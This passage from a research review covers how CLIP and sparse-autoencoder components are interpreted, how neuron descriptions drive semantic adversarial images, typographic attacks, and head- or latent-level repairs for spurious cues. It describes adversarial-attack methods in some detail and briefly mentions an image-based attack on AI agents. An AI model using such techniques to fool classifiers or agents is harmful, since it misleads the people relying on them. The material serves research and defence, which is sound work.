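Unlike neurons, which are a fixed part of a trained model, an SAE's latents depend on how the SAE was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. They suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

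*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that language-model SAEs across many settings have a large stable set of latents alongside an unstable one, and that longer training doesn't remove the unstable latents. The stable set almost vanished in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Automatic labelling could still give the latents from this random-weight model high scores, so a convincing label doesn't show that a model learned the concept.

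Two latents can also write in the same direction but be active on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when a latent is missing. He matched latents from different SAEs by direction, removed each one separately from an image encoder, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. The error was

(squared distance between the two changes) / (squared size of the first change)

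and a pair passed if this was at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much would only just pass. In three settings with DINOv2 and SigLIP, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs whose directions stayed random. So many latents do have a reproducible effect, but someone who explains a prediction with one SAE can't assume that another would give the same explanation.

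Some SAEs are designed to be more stable. Bağcı and colleagues report 86.9% similarity between runs for archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from real data points, and 91.7% for DUNE. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs to starting every run from the same clusters. DUNE has no random starting values, so its figure isn't directly comparable with those of SAEs that have them.

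Standard tests may not reveal whether an SAE has learned anything meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while keeping parts of them random or nearly random. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

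Vision SAEs may be harder to imitate with random directions. In Li's experiments on layer 6 of DINOv2, SAEs with random directions left 18.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.5% for trained ones, and needed twice as many active latents. Still, the high ratings for latents in vision studies would be more convincing if the raters had also seen latents from partly random SAEs.

### Comparing the units on equal terms

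In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents from the language model Gemma-2-2B in many contexts. The resulting changes in the word scores rarely lay along a single direction, even though a latent always writes in the same direction. A neuron-head pair, by contrast, has one fixed direction in CLIP's output.

This difference doesn't show that pairs are better units. Hoang and colleagues measured total effects by recomputing the later layers, whereas the decomposition into pairs follows one linear path and holds the attention weights fixed. CLIP's neurons also look less consistent when judged by total effects than by second-order effects.

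The second-order method could provide a fairer comparison because its formula also applies to units other than neurons. If a latent k in the residual stream writes along dₖ, its contribution through a later head has direction PWdₖ, and its size is the latent's activation on each token, weighted by the head's attention. Researchers could then compare neurons, latents, neuron-head pairs and latent-head pairs in the same CLIP model by keeping an equal number of each and measuring how much accuracy remains. The SAE's reconstruction error would need its own term in the sum, which would show how much of the output the latents leave unexplained.

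## How are neuron descriptions used to generate adversarial images?

If a neuron writes towards both "elephant" and "dog", adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP more likely to label the picture "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues use this idea to generate semantic adversarial images, which are natural-looking images that CLIP misclassifies because of the objects in them. They find these objects in the neurons' sparse text decompositions. The attack also tests these descriptions, since a wrong description should suggest objects that have no effect on the label.

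### From two classes to a list of words

The method starts with two classes, c₁ and c₂. The images will show c₁, and the aim is to make CLIP label them c₂. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the instructions for generating the images make the roles clear.) In the example, c₁ is "cat" and c₂ is "dog". The difference between their text vectors is

v = t(c₂) − t(c₁)

Anything that moves the image vector along v raises the score of "dog" relative to "cat". The dot product ⟨v, rₙ⟩ therefore measures how strongly neuron n's direction bears on the choice between the two classes. Gandelsman and colleagues call on the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32 for which this alignment has the largest absolute value, about 1% of the neurons in those layers. They then give each word j in a pool of 30,000 common English words a contribution score:

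score(j) = Σₙ γₙⱼ · ⟨v, rₙ⟩

Here γₙⱼ is the word's weight in neuron n's text decomposition, or zero if the word isn't in the list. Suppose there are only two neurons and two words:

| Neuron | Alignment with v | Weight of "elephant" | Weight of "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The scores are

elephant: 0.5 × 1.2 + (−0.3) × (−0.4) = 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72

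sofa: 0.5 × 0.1 + (−0.3) × 0.9 = 0.05 − 0.27 = −0.22

"Elephant" is a promising cue for making a cat look like a dog, while "sofa" should make the label "cat" more secure. Neuron B adds 0.12 to the score of "elephant" because its alignment (−0.3) and its weight for "elephant" (−0.4) are both negative, meaning its direction points away from both "dog" and "elephant". The arbitrary sign of a principal component doesn't affect the scores, since reversing B's direction would change its alignment to 0.3 and its weights to 0.4 and −0.9, leaving the products the same. A bigger concern is that a negative weight in a text decomposition may only correct for other texts in the sum, in which case the 0.12 would not be evidence that neuron B is related to elephants.

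The scores also have a simple interpretation as a whole. Since each rₙ is approximately the weighted sum of its texts, adding up the neurons gives

Σₙ ⟨v, rₙ⟩ rₙ ≈ Σⱼ score(j) · tⱼ

So the scores are the weights in a text approximation of a single vector, v after it has passed through the selected neurons' directions. If those directions were spread evenly over the joint space, this vector would point roughly the same way as v, and the neurons would add little to what we can learn from the class names alone. The method can find surprising cues only because the directions are uneven, so that "dog" and "elephant" share more neurons than we would expect from their meanings.

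The attack needs objects that activate a neuron, but the word lists describe what the neuron writes. The method therefore works only to the extent that neurons respond to the same things they write towards.

### From words to pictures

Gandelsman and colleagues first remove words that are too close in meaning to c₂. They then give the 25 highest-scoring words to the language model LLaMA 3 and ask it for 50 short image descriptions. Each description must name c₁, use as many of the words as possible and almost no others, and avoid c₂ and its synonyms.

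Many common words don't correspond to anything visible, so the prompt also includes an instruction to use concrete substitutes, such as the Eiffel Tower in the background or a sign with the city's name for "Paris". Some of the images may therefore contain written words, which can themselves influence CLIP.

The researchers discard descriptions that name c₂ and choose ten of the rest at random. The text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF generates ten images from each description. The researchers then look through the images and remove any that show c₂ or don't show c₁. CLIP labels the images by choosing between the two class names.

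No step requires training or a search over pixels, and calculating the word scores takes little compute once the decompositions exist. The attacker needs CLIP's weights to find the words, but not to generate the images.

### Results for five pairs of classes

The experiment used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Three baselines used the same language model and image generator. One took its words from 100 random neurons. Another used the neurons' total effects instead of their second-order effects to find the directions and words. The third ignored the neurons and used the words whose text vectors were most similar to v.

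The table gives the number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. "Dog → deer" means that the images show dogs and are meant to make CLIP label them as deer.

| Pair | Second-order effects | Similar words | Total effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 5.0 ± 2.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
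| Ship → truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.3 ± 1.9 |

For the fifth pair, horse → automobile, the second-order method fooled CLIP with 5.3 ± 1.9 images, its lowest rate. The second-order method had the highest rate of the four methods for every pair. Over the four pairs in the table, it averaged 10.9 images, compared with 2.4 for similar words, 1.8 for total effects and 0.5 for random neurons.

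The evidence is strongest for dog → deer, where the rate was more than three times that of the best baseline, and for ship → truck, where no baseline ever fooled CLIP. It is weaker for the other two pairs, because the spread overlaps with that of similar words for bird → frog and with that of random neurons for ship → automobile. If the published figures are averages of plain counts, the three second-order runs for ship → automobile must have produced either 1, 8 and 12 successes or 2, 6 and 13, and the random-neuron runs 0, 0 and 4. In that case, one random-neuron run did better than the worst second-order run.

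Such large swings are not surprising, because the 100 images in a run come from only ten descriptions, and one description that happens to work well can account for ten successes. Three runs are therefore closer to 30 independent trials than to 300.

The images have to be checked by hand because an image of a deer that CLIP labels "deer" isn't an error. But images that are hard to make out require judgement, and the published procedure doesn't include a check by people who didn't know which method had produced each image. It is also unclear whether the removed images still count towards the 100. If they do, the share of valid images that fooled CLIP is higher than it appears from the table.

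The success rates also depend on CLIP choosing between only two classes. Suppose an image of a dog has a similarity of 0.24 to "dog", 0.25 to "deer" and 0.30 to "forest". If the only options are "dog" and "deer", CLIP labels it "deer" and the attack counts as a success. If "forest" is also an option, CLIP labels it "forest", which is still wrong but isn't the error the attack was designed to cause. The results therefore can't be carried over to a classifier with many classes, where errors of any kind might be more common but errors towards the chosen class rarer.

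Gandelsman and colleagues describe the method as mass production of adversarial images. At the measured rates, producing 1,000 successful images would take between about 4,400 and 19,000 attempts, depending on the pair. This would hardly stop an attacker who can run CLIP and keep only the images that it misclassifies. The low rates matter more for the scientific claim, because the predicted cues usually fail to change the label.

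The success rate can be low even when the words are right. The image still contains an object of the correct class, and the rate counts only the cases in which the cue outweighs everything this object contributes. A cue can therefore move the image vector a long way towards c₂ without changing the label.

### What the baselines show about the neurons

In the random-neuron baseline, the language model also gets up to 25 words to work into its scenes. Those scenes almost never fooled CLIP, so clutter and odd combinations of objects can't explain the results. The words have to be relevant to the classes, but this baseline doesn't test whether neurons are a good way to find such words.

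The comparison with similar words is closer to such a test, because that baseline uses only CLIP's text encoder. Its lower success rates suggest that the image encoder's weights contain information about likely confusions that is not available from the class names alone. However, the filter for synonyms of c₂ probably removes more words from this list than from the others, because the words most similar to v tend to be near-synonyms of c₂. It would help to add a baseline in which a language model, without using CLIP, lists things that often appear in photographs of deer. If images of dogs with those things fooled CLIP just as often, the associations found through the neurons would be ordinary ones between objects and places.

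The total-effect baseline is harder to interpret. It summarizes each neuron's total effects with one direction, but one direction captures far less of the variance in total effects than in second-order effects. The result shows that second-order directions are a better source of words, but total effects could still be as informative about what a neuron does, because most of the information in them never reached the language model.

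None of the baselines shows that the selected neurons cause the errors. If an elephant in the image does make CLIP more likely to answer "dog", the effect could run through neurons outside the selected 100, through longer routes in the network, or through the attention heads' response to a crowded scene. The published heatmaps narrow this down only slightly, because they locate the cause in the image but not in the network. In the examples shown, the patches with the spurious objects contribute most to the wrong label and the patches with the real object contribute least.

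Two more measurements would connect the errors to the neurons. Researchers could calculate the selected neurons' second-order effects on the successful images and check whether these effects point towards c₂ more than they do on ordinary images of c₁. They could then replace the effects with their averages and see how often the correct label returns, compared with doing the same for 100 other neurons of similar strength. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) already use this kind of intervention on other units in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They look for spurious cues in vision transformer circuits and check them by changing the model's internal features instead of generating images.

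### Earlier attacks built from explanations

Researchers used explanations of a network's internals to design misleading images several years before the work on CLIP's neurons. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the patterns that the image classifier InceptionV1 detects and compared those that favour one class with those that favour another. A pattern that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled both a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

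The researchers tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 images of the class concerned. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it wasn't just covering up the original object. These rates are much higher than those for CLIP, but people had chosen the patches from promising individual comparisons, and a pasted photograph can be more prominent than an object in a generated scene.

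In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described each neuron in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier with a logical formula for what activates it, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Only the classifier's final step lies between these neurons and the classes, so the weight between a neuron and a class directly gave the neuron's contribution to that class. A neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole". When the researchers turned the water in a picture blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto".

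This approach avoids the gap in the CLIP method because its descriptions cover what activates a neuron and the weights cover the effect of that activation. It was practical because the neurons were close to the output. The neurons in CLIP's layers 8 to 10 act through later attention heads, so a comparable attack would need one description of what activates each neuron and another of what it writes.

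Mu and Andreas also tried their pictures on other networks trained on the same data. The blue water misled several of them, which suggests a bias in the training images. Another picture, of a corridor with an igloo pasted into it, was classified as a "clean room" only by the network they had analyzed. An attack derived from one model's neurons can therefore expose either a problem with the data or a quirk of that model, and only testing other models can show which. The published success rates for CLIP cover one model. Mu and Andreas gave individual examples instead of rates, and they warn against treating such explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

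In both of these studies, people had to spot a suspicious pattern and choose a picture to paste. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) still relied on people at this step. An image generator first produced artificial patches that could mislead a classifier on any image of a class, and the researchers then looked for natural objects that the patches resembled. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search in four steps:

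1. Generate ten artificial patches that make images of one class look like another to the classifier.
2. Record the activity that these patches, and 265,457 natural images, produce in the classifier's last hidden layer.
3. Keep the 300 natural images whose activity is most similar to that of an artificial patch, leaving out any for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely labels.
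4. Paste these into 50 images of the original class and keep the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target.

The researchers knew of nine earlier attacks of this type on ImageNet classifiers, and the search reproduced all of them. It also found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope tends to produce the label "carton", presumably because cats often sit in boxes. Other confusions, such as one between red or orange cars and fiddler crabs, had no such explanation in the data.

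Casper and colleagues then attacked each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, targeting the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% changed the label to the target on at least half of the images, after subtracting the rate without the patch. As a control, they cut patches from pictures of the target class, and 10.4% of these succeeded. Since even these patches usually failed, CLIP's low rates are less surprising.

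Unrelated classes were much harder to confuse. When the researchers tried to get clothing classified as traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images. The CLIP results loosely fit this pattern, with the highest rates for dog → deer and bird → frog and the lowest for horse → automobile. However, five pairs are too few to establish the pattern, and the rate for ships and trucks was also low even though both are vehicles.

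### Pixel attacks and generated images

The better-known type of adversarial image looks unchanged to a person. The attacker starts with a correctly classified image x and adds a small change δ to its pixels,

x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε limits the size of the change. The classifier's gradient shows how each pixel affects the score, so an optimizer can adjust thousands of them slightly in the most damaging direction. Nothing about the result needs to make sense to a person, and a list of the altered pixels explains very little about what the network has learned.

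Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, compared such attacks with newer ones that generate whole images. The table shows how often ImageNet classifiers mislabelled images made to fool one of them, ResNet-50:

| Images | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 2.9–10.9% |
| PGD (pixel attack) | 99.4% | 4.4–11.8% |
| AutoAttack (pixel attack) | 100% | 3.9–13.3% |
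| Generated with the classifier's gradient | 99.9% | 29.7–44.3% |
| NatADiff | 99.3% | 45.3–72.1% |

The pixel attacks almost always fooled the classifier they were made for but had little effect on the others. The generated images fooled those other classifiers far more often. Collins and colleagues attribute this to cues that different networks learn independently from similar data. For example, a network that relies on the ocean to recognize sharks may misclassify a shark lying on sand, and so may many other networks trained on photographs of sharks at sea.

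NatADiff uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. At each step, it steers the image towards the true class and, less strongly, towards a prompt that names both the true class and the target class, such as "banana and burger". It also adds the attacked classifier's gradient, averaged over transformed copies of the image so that tiny pixel changes cancel out and only visible features have much influence. The result might be a burger with some features of a banana.

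NatADiff's strategy differs from the one used on CLIP's neurons, which keeps the second class out of the picture and searches for unrelated objects that have the same effect. NatADiff has a much higher success rate, but the two rates aren't comparable, because NatADiff had access to the classifier's gradient and the classifiers had a thousand labels to choose from. NatADiff's images can also contain parts of the wrong class, which makes some of the "errors" less clear-cut. Its rate counts every wrong label, including those given to images in which the generator failed to draw the true class properly. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that such flaws inflate one set of their results.

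The neuron-based method is a much weaker attack than a pixel attack or NatADiff. Its advantage is that every image comes with a hypothesis in words about why CLIP should fail. A person can check this hypothesis, and it might apply to many other images.

Generated images can also be used to attack AI agents that choose between options based on images. *TRAP* (2025) presents such an attack, which manipulates the images through a model's embeddings and needs no access to the model's parameters.

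### Attack success as a test of interpretability

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest using their attack to evaluate interpretability methods, because it needs no optimization and little computing power. A method that yields a better understanding of a model should lead to more successful attacks. In their own table, for example, attacks based on second-order effects succeed more often than attacks based on total effects.

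One strength of the proposal is that attacks test descriptions on new images, unlike comparisons with a neuron's top images, and a plausible but false description does not help an attack succeed. The comparison between methods is also reasonably fair because they all use the same language model and image generator, even if a better generator would raise every success rate.

Pixel attacks fool a classifier almost every time without revealing how it works. A successful attack is therefore evidence for an explanation only if the attacker has nothing else to work with. The neuron-based attack nearly meets this condition, because the language model receives only a list of words and the class names. The language model's own knowledge could still help, though. If the list is vague and the task is to describe a dog, it might produce a woodland scene that would have misled CLIP anyway.

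A failed attack is also hard to interpret, because the word may be wrong, the generator may have left the object out, or the real animal may have been too prominent. The method uses only neurons that matter for the two classes, so it doesn't test the descriptions of other neurons.

Testing one word at a time would address several of these problems. For each word, an experimenter could generate many pictures of a cat with that object and many of a cat with an unrelated object, then measure the average difference along v. This would detect an object's effect on the image vector even when the label doesn't change. Across a few hundred words, the shifts should follow the contribution scores, and objects with negative scores, like the sofa in the earlier example, should make CLIP more confident that it sees a cat. That result would be much more convincing than a difference of a few images in 100.

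Experimenters can also test tools on planted errors, where they know the right answer in advance. Alongside their automated attacks, Casper and colleagues implanted trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a chosen mistake, in image classifiers and compared how well nine tools helped people identify the triggers. Their own search method and the artificial patches it builds on did best overall, and combinations of tools did better than single ones. A tool that finds planted triggers may not be equally good at finding confusions that arise in training, so the two types of test complement each other.

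### Training on the adversarial images

Gandelsman and colleagues propose fine-tuning CLIP on these adversarial images to make it more robust, but leave this to future work. Casper and colleagues made a similar suggestion for their pasted patches. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial images created using text descriptions, but it creates them by altering pixels, so it doesn't test Gandelsman and colleagues' proposal.

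The method would be hard to scale to datasets with many classes. Each ordered pair of classes needs its own words and images. CIFAR-10's ten classes form 90 such pairs, but ImageNet's thousand form 999,000, too many to check by hand. A defender would have to concentrate on the confusions that matter most, such as those between traffic signs. Gandelsman and colleagues show a few traffic-sign examples but give no success rates for them.

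Fine-tuning might also replace one spurious cue with another. If every training picture of an elephant also shows a cat, CLIP could learn to associate elephants with cats. It could also learn to recognize the style of the image generator and behave as before on photographs. A fair test would therefore include elephants alongside both cats and dogs, and would measure accuracy on real photographs and on cues left out of the training. It would also measure zero-shot accuracy on unrelated classes, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of images could damage CLIP's general ability.

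## Which classifier failures have been traced to internal components, and can they be repaired?

Fine-tuning CLIP on misleading images changes many of its weights to correct one fault. If researchers know which component carries a misleading cue, they can remove or weaken only that component. They have done this for image backgrounds and words written in a picture, and have used a similar approach to correct a medical classifier that relied on a red tint. These repairs act on attention heads, SAE latents or directions in the image vector, not on individual MLP neurons.

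### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues introduced the Waterbirds dataset in 2019. It combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with separate photographs of water and land, which gives four groups of images. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier is least accurate.

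Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions of CLIP's late attention heads and labelled each head's role by hand. They then replaced the direct contributions of all the heads labelled "geolocation" or "image location" with their averages. This required no training. The table shows zero-shot accuracy before and after, in percent:

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
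|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

In ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2%. Both mismatched groups improved, so the model didn't simply start to answer "landbird" more often. The background still affected accuracy, though: ViT-L/14 was 47.1 points more accurate on landbirds over land than on landbirds over water before the change, and 22.0 points more accurate afterwards. Some background information probably reaches the output through other heads.

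Worst-group accuracy understates how well the repair of ViT-H/14 worked. Removing location heads raised worst-group accuracy by only 6.1 points, but it cut the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land from 32.6 to 19.0 points. The model is poor at recognizing waterbirds on any background, which removing these heads can't fix.

As a control, the researchers removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result. Worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 was then 57.7%, so a lucky choice of heads can produce 10 of the 25 points gained by removing the location heads. For ViT-B/16 it was 52.3%, an improvement more than half as large as the one from removing the location heads. Removing the location heads still worked better in all three models, even though taking the best of five random trials makes this a demanding control.

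In Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 7.5 points on waterbirds over water, where the background had been helping. The drop could be larger on other tasks, since a classifier that has to recognize beaches or subway stations needs the information in these heads. The method also requires someone to know already that the background is the problem.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to remove the same cue at an earlier stage. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32 and compared each latent's average activation on images with and without the cue. One layer at a time, they zeroed every latent whose average was higher with the cue by more than a threshold chosen on validation images, and let the later layers recompute.

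On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best layer, and it didn't change in seven of the twelve layers. It reached 36.6% when the researchers allowed the other groups to lose up to 4 points. The method worked better on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is a spurious cue for gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% while overall accuracy also rose slightly, and allowing the 4-point loss raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7%. These are the best results from several SAEs and layers, so they probably overstate what a user should expect.

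Under the stricter rule, the best layer was layer 2 for backgrounds and layers 7 and 8 for hair. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues are easier to separate early, before the network mixes them with other features, and local cues later. This is plausible, but they have only one example of each kind of cue, and under the looser rule the best layer for backgrounds was layer 5.

### Heads that read written words

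In 2021, Goh and colleagues described multimodal neurons in CLIP, which respond to different renditions of the same subject. They also showed that CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone adds a word to an image to change its label. For example, writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP label it "tiger". Multimodal neurons could be one cause. If the same neuron responds to both a tiger and the word "tiger", the activation it passes to later layers doesn't distinguish between them.

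In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that carry information about written words to the class token. They trained linear classifiers on the class token after each layer to predict either the object or the word added to the image. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and increased sharply in the second half of the network. Attention blocks generally made both easier to read from the class token, and MLP blocks generally made both harder.

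The researchers therefore concentrated on attention heads. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

score = average of (attention on patches with text) / (attention on all image patches)

If the class token gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.4 to patches with text and 0.1 to the other patches, the score for that image is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the network. Their method, also called Dyslexify, uses these scores to choose which heads to remove:

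1. Rank all heads by their score.
2. Remove the next head and measure accuracy on ordinary images and on images with misleading words.
3. Restore the head if removing it doesn't improve accuracy on the images with misleading words.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help.

"Removing" a head here means setting its output to the class token to zero and leaving its output to the image tokens unchanged. The table shows results for five open CLIP models. The first two accuracy columns are for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without a misleading word on each image. The last column shows how often the model picks the right word from a short list when given a picture of a word.

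| Model | Heads removed | Misleading words | Ordinary images | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

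The defence recovers between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the misleading words, and ordinary ImageNet-100 accuracy falls by less than one point. Accuracy can fall further on more specialized datasets, by up to 1.7 points for ViT-L on types of aircraft. The main drawback is that the models' ability to read falls by 12 to 31 points. This is expected, since the removed heads were used for reading, but it makes the edited models unsuitable for any task that involves text.

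Another experiment supports the claim that these heads carry information about the words in an image. Hufe and colleagues kept the selected heads but changed how much attention they gave to the class token instead of the image. Raising the attention on the class token weakened the attack, and lowering it strengthened the attack. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head normally gives more attention to the image when the image contains text. It also did so on some ordinary photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags.

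Blurring the text in images is a strong practical alternative to Dyslexify and needs no knowledge of CLIP's internals. The researchers ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found. Accuracy on images with misleading words was higher than with Dyslexify in all five models (for example, 75.1% instead of 72.2% in ViT-L), and ordinary accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every image, whereas the heads need to be removed only once. But the better argument for Dyslexify is scientific, because it shows that a small set of heads accounts for most of the failure.

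Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding misleading text to the images lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the text heads raised accuracy on the attacked images to 81.4%. On another dataset, the attack lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and removing the heads raised it only to 24.4%.

They did not test attacks designed to get around the defence, arguing that an attacker can't use gradients to optimize written text. But an attacker could still try many words, sizes and positions and keep whatever works, so the defence may be weaker against someone who knows about it.

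### Suppressing text latents

Joseph and colleagues used SAE latents to defend against the same attack. They compared ImageNet-100 images with and without an added word, selected the latents in CLIP's last layer that were much more active when the word was present, and then included latents with similar directions. This produced a set of 495 latents out of 49,152. Setting them to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

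Three benchmarks consist of photographs with handwritten notes attached. The table gives accuracy before and after each defence. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra token to put before each class name.

| Benchmark | Images | Dyslexify, ViT-L | Defense-Prefix, ViT-L | SAE latents, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 54.4 → 62.2 | 66 → 72 |
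| Materzyńska and colleagues | 180 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 50.6 → 82.8 | 54 → 79 |
| PAINT | 110 | 61.8 → 76.4 | 61.8 → 71.8 | 63 → 67 |

The models differ, so the last column can't be compared directly with the other two. Joseph and colleagues claim the best result to date on PAINT, but their 67% is only about one image better than Defense-Prefix's 66% on the same model. Combining the two defences is more promising, with 88% on the benchmark by Materzyńska and colleagues, compared with 79% for the latents alone and 83% for Defense-Prefix alone.

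The same study measured how precisely individual latents can control CLIP's output. The researchers fixed one latent at a high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over images. The score is close to 1 if a latent moves nearly all the probability to one word, and about 0.25 if it divides the probability equally between four. The score doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" can score as highly as one that promotes "carrot" and "turnip".

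Of 12,000 latents tested in the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10. Joseph and colleagues also compared a quarter of the SAE's latents with a quarter of the residual stream's channels, which they call neurons. The roughly 12,300 latents gave access to about 550 words and the 192 channels to about 50, so the channels gave access to more words per unit. The SAE offers more controls mainly because it has 64 times as many units, much as neuron-head pairs offer more choice than whole neurons.

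### Finding cues nobody was looking for

The location heads and the text heads were both found by looking for a known problem. *From What to How* describes a way to find unexpected cues by measuring how much each SAE latent contributes to a single prediction. Its SAE has 30,000 latents and takes the class token after CLIP's last block as input.

The quantity to estimate is the fall in an image's similarity to a text when one latent is set to zero. For a latent with activation a, the estimate is a times the gradient of the similarity with respect to a. Leaving out layer normalization, this gives

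contribution ≈ (a / ‖x‖) · (⟨v, t⟩ − y · ⟨v, x⟩ / ‖x‖)

where x is the image vector, v the latent's direction in the joint space, t the text vector scaled to length 1, and y the cosine similarity between image and text. The logit lens uses only the match between v and t. The second part of the formula corrects for the effect on the image vector's length.

In the toy space where "dog" is (1, 0), the image vector (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8 with "dog". Suppose one latent contributes (1, 0) to this vector. Its estimated contribution to the cosine is (1/5) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.072, and removing it actually lowers the cosine by 0.093. Another latent contributes (0.8, 0.6), which points the same way as the image vector. Its logit-lens score is 0.8, but its estimated contribution to the cosine is (1/5) × (0.8 − 0.8 × 1) = 0. This estimate is correct because removing the latent only shortens the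 image vector, which leaves the cosine at 0.8.

The researchers tested the estimates by removing latents in order of estimated contribution, and by removing all latents and then adding them back. The gradient methods performed best overall. Multiplying the logit lens score by the activation worked almost as well for removing latents but less well for adding them back.

To find failures, they recorded how much each latent usually contributes to a class on images of that class. They then looked at other images that CLIP scored highly for the class, and flagged latents that contributed at least three standard deviations more than usual. People inspected the flagged cases and found 232 failures:

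- 76 involved ambiguous words, such as "crane".
- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", where an image can match part of the name without showing the right thing.
- 21 involved written words in the image.
- 57 involved spurious visual cues.

Better prompts can repair some of these without any change to the image encoder. The next table shows the change in AUC, here the probability that a true image of the class scores higher than a misleading one:

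| Failure | Sentence templates | Longer class names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Written words | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious cues | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Longer names help most with ambiguous words such as "crane", because they can specify which meaning is intended. Prompts had no measurable effect on spurious cues, which suggests that these need a repair on the image side.

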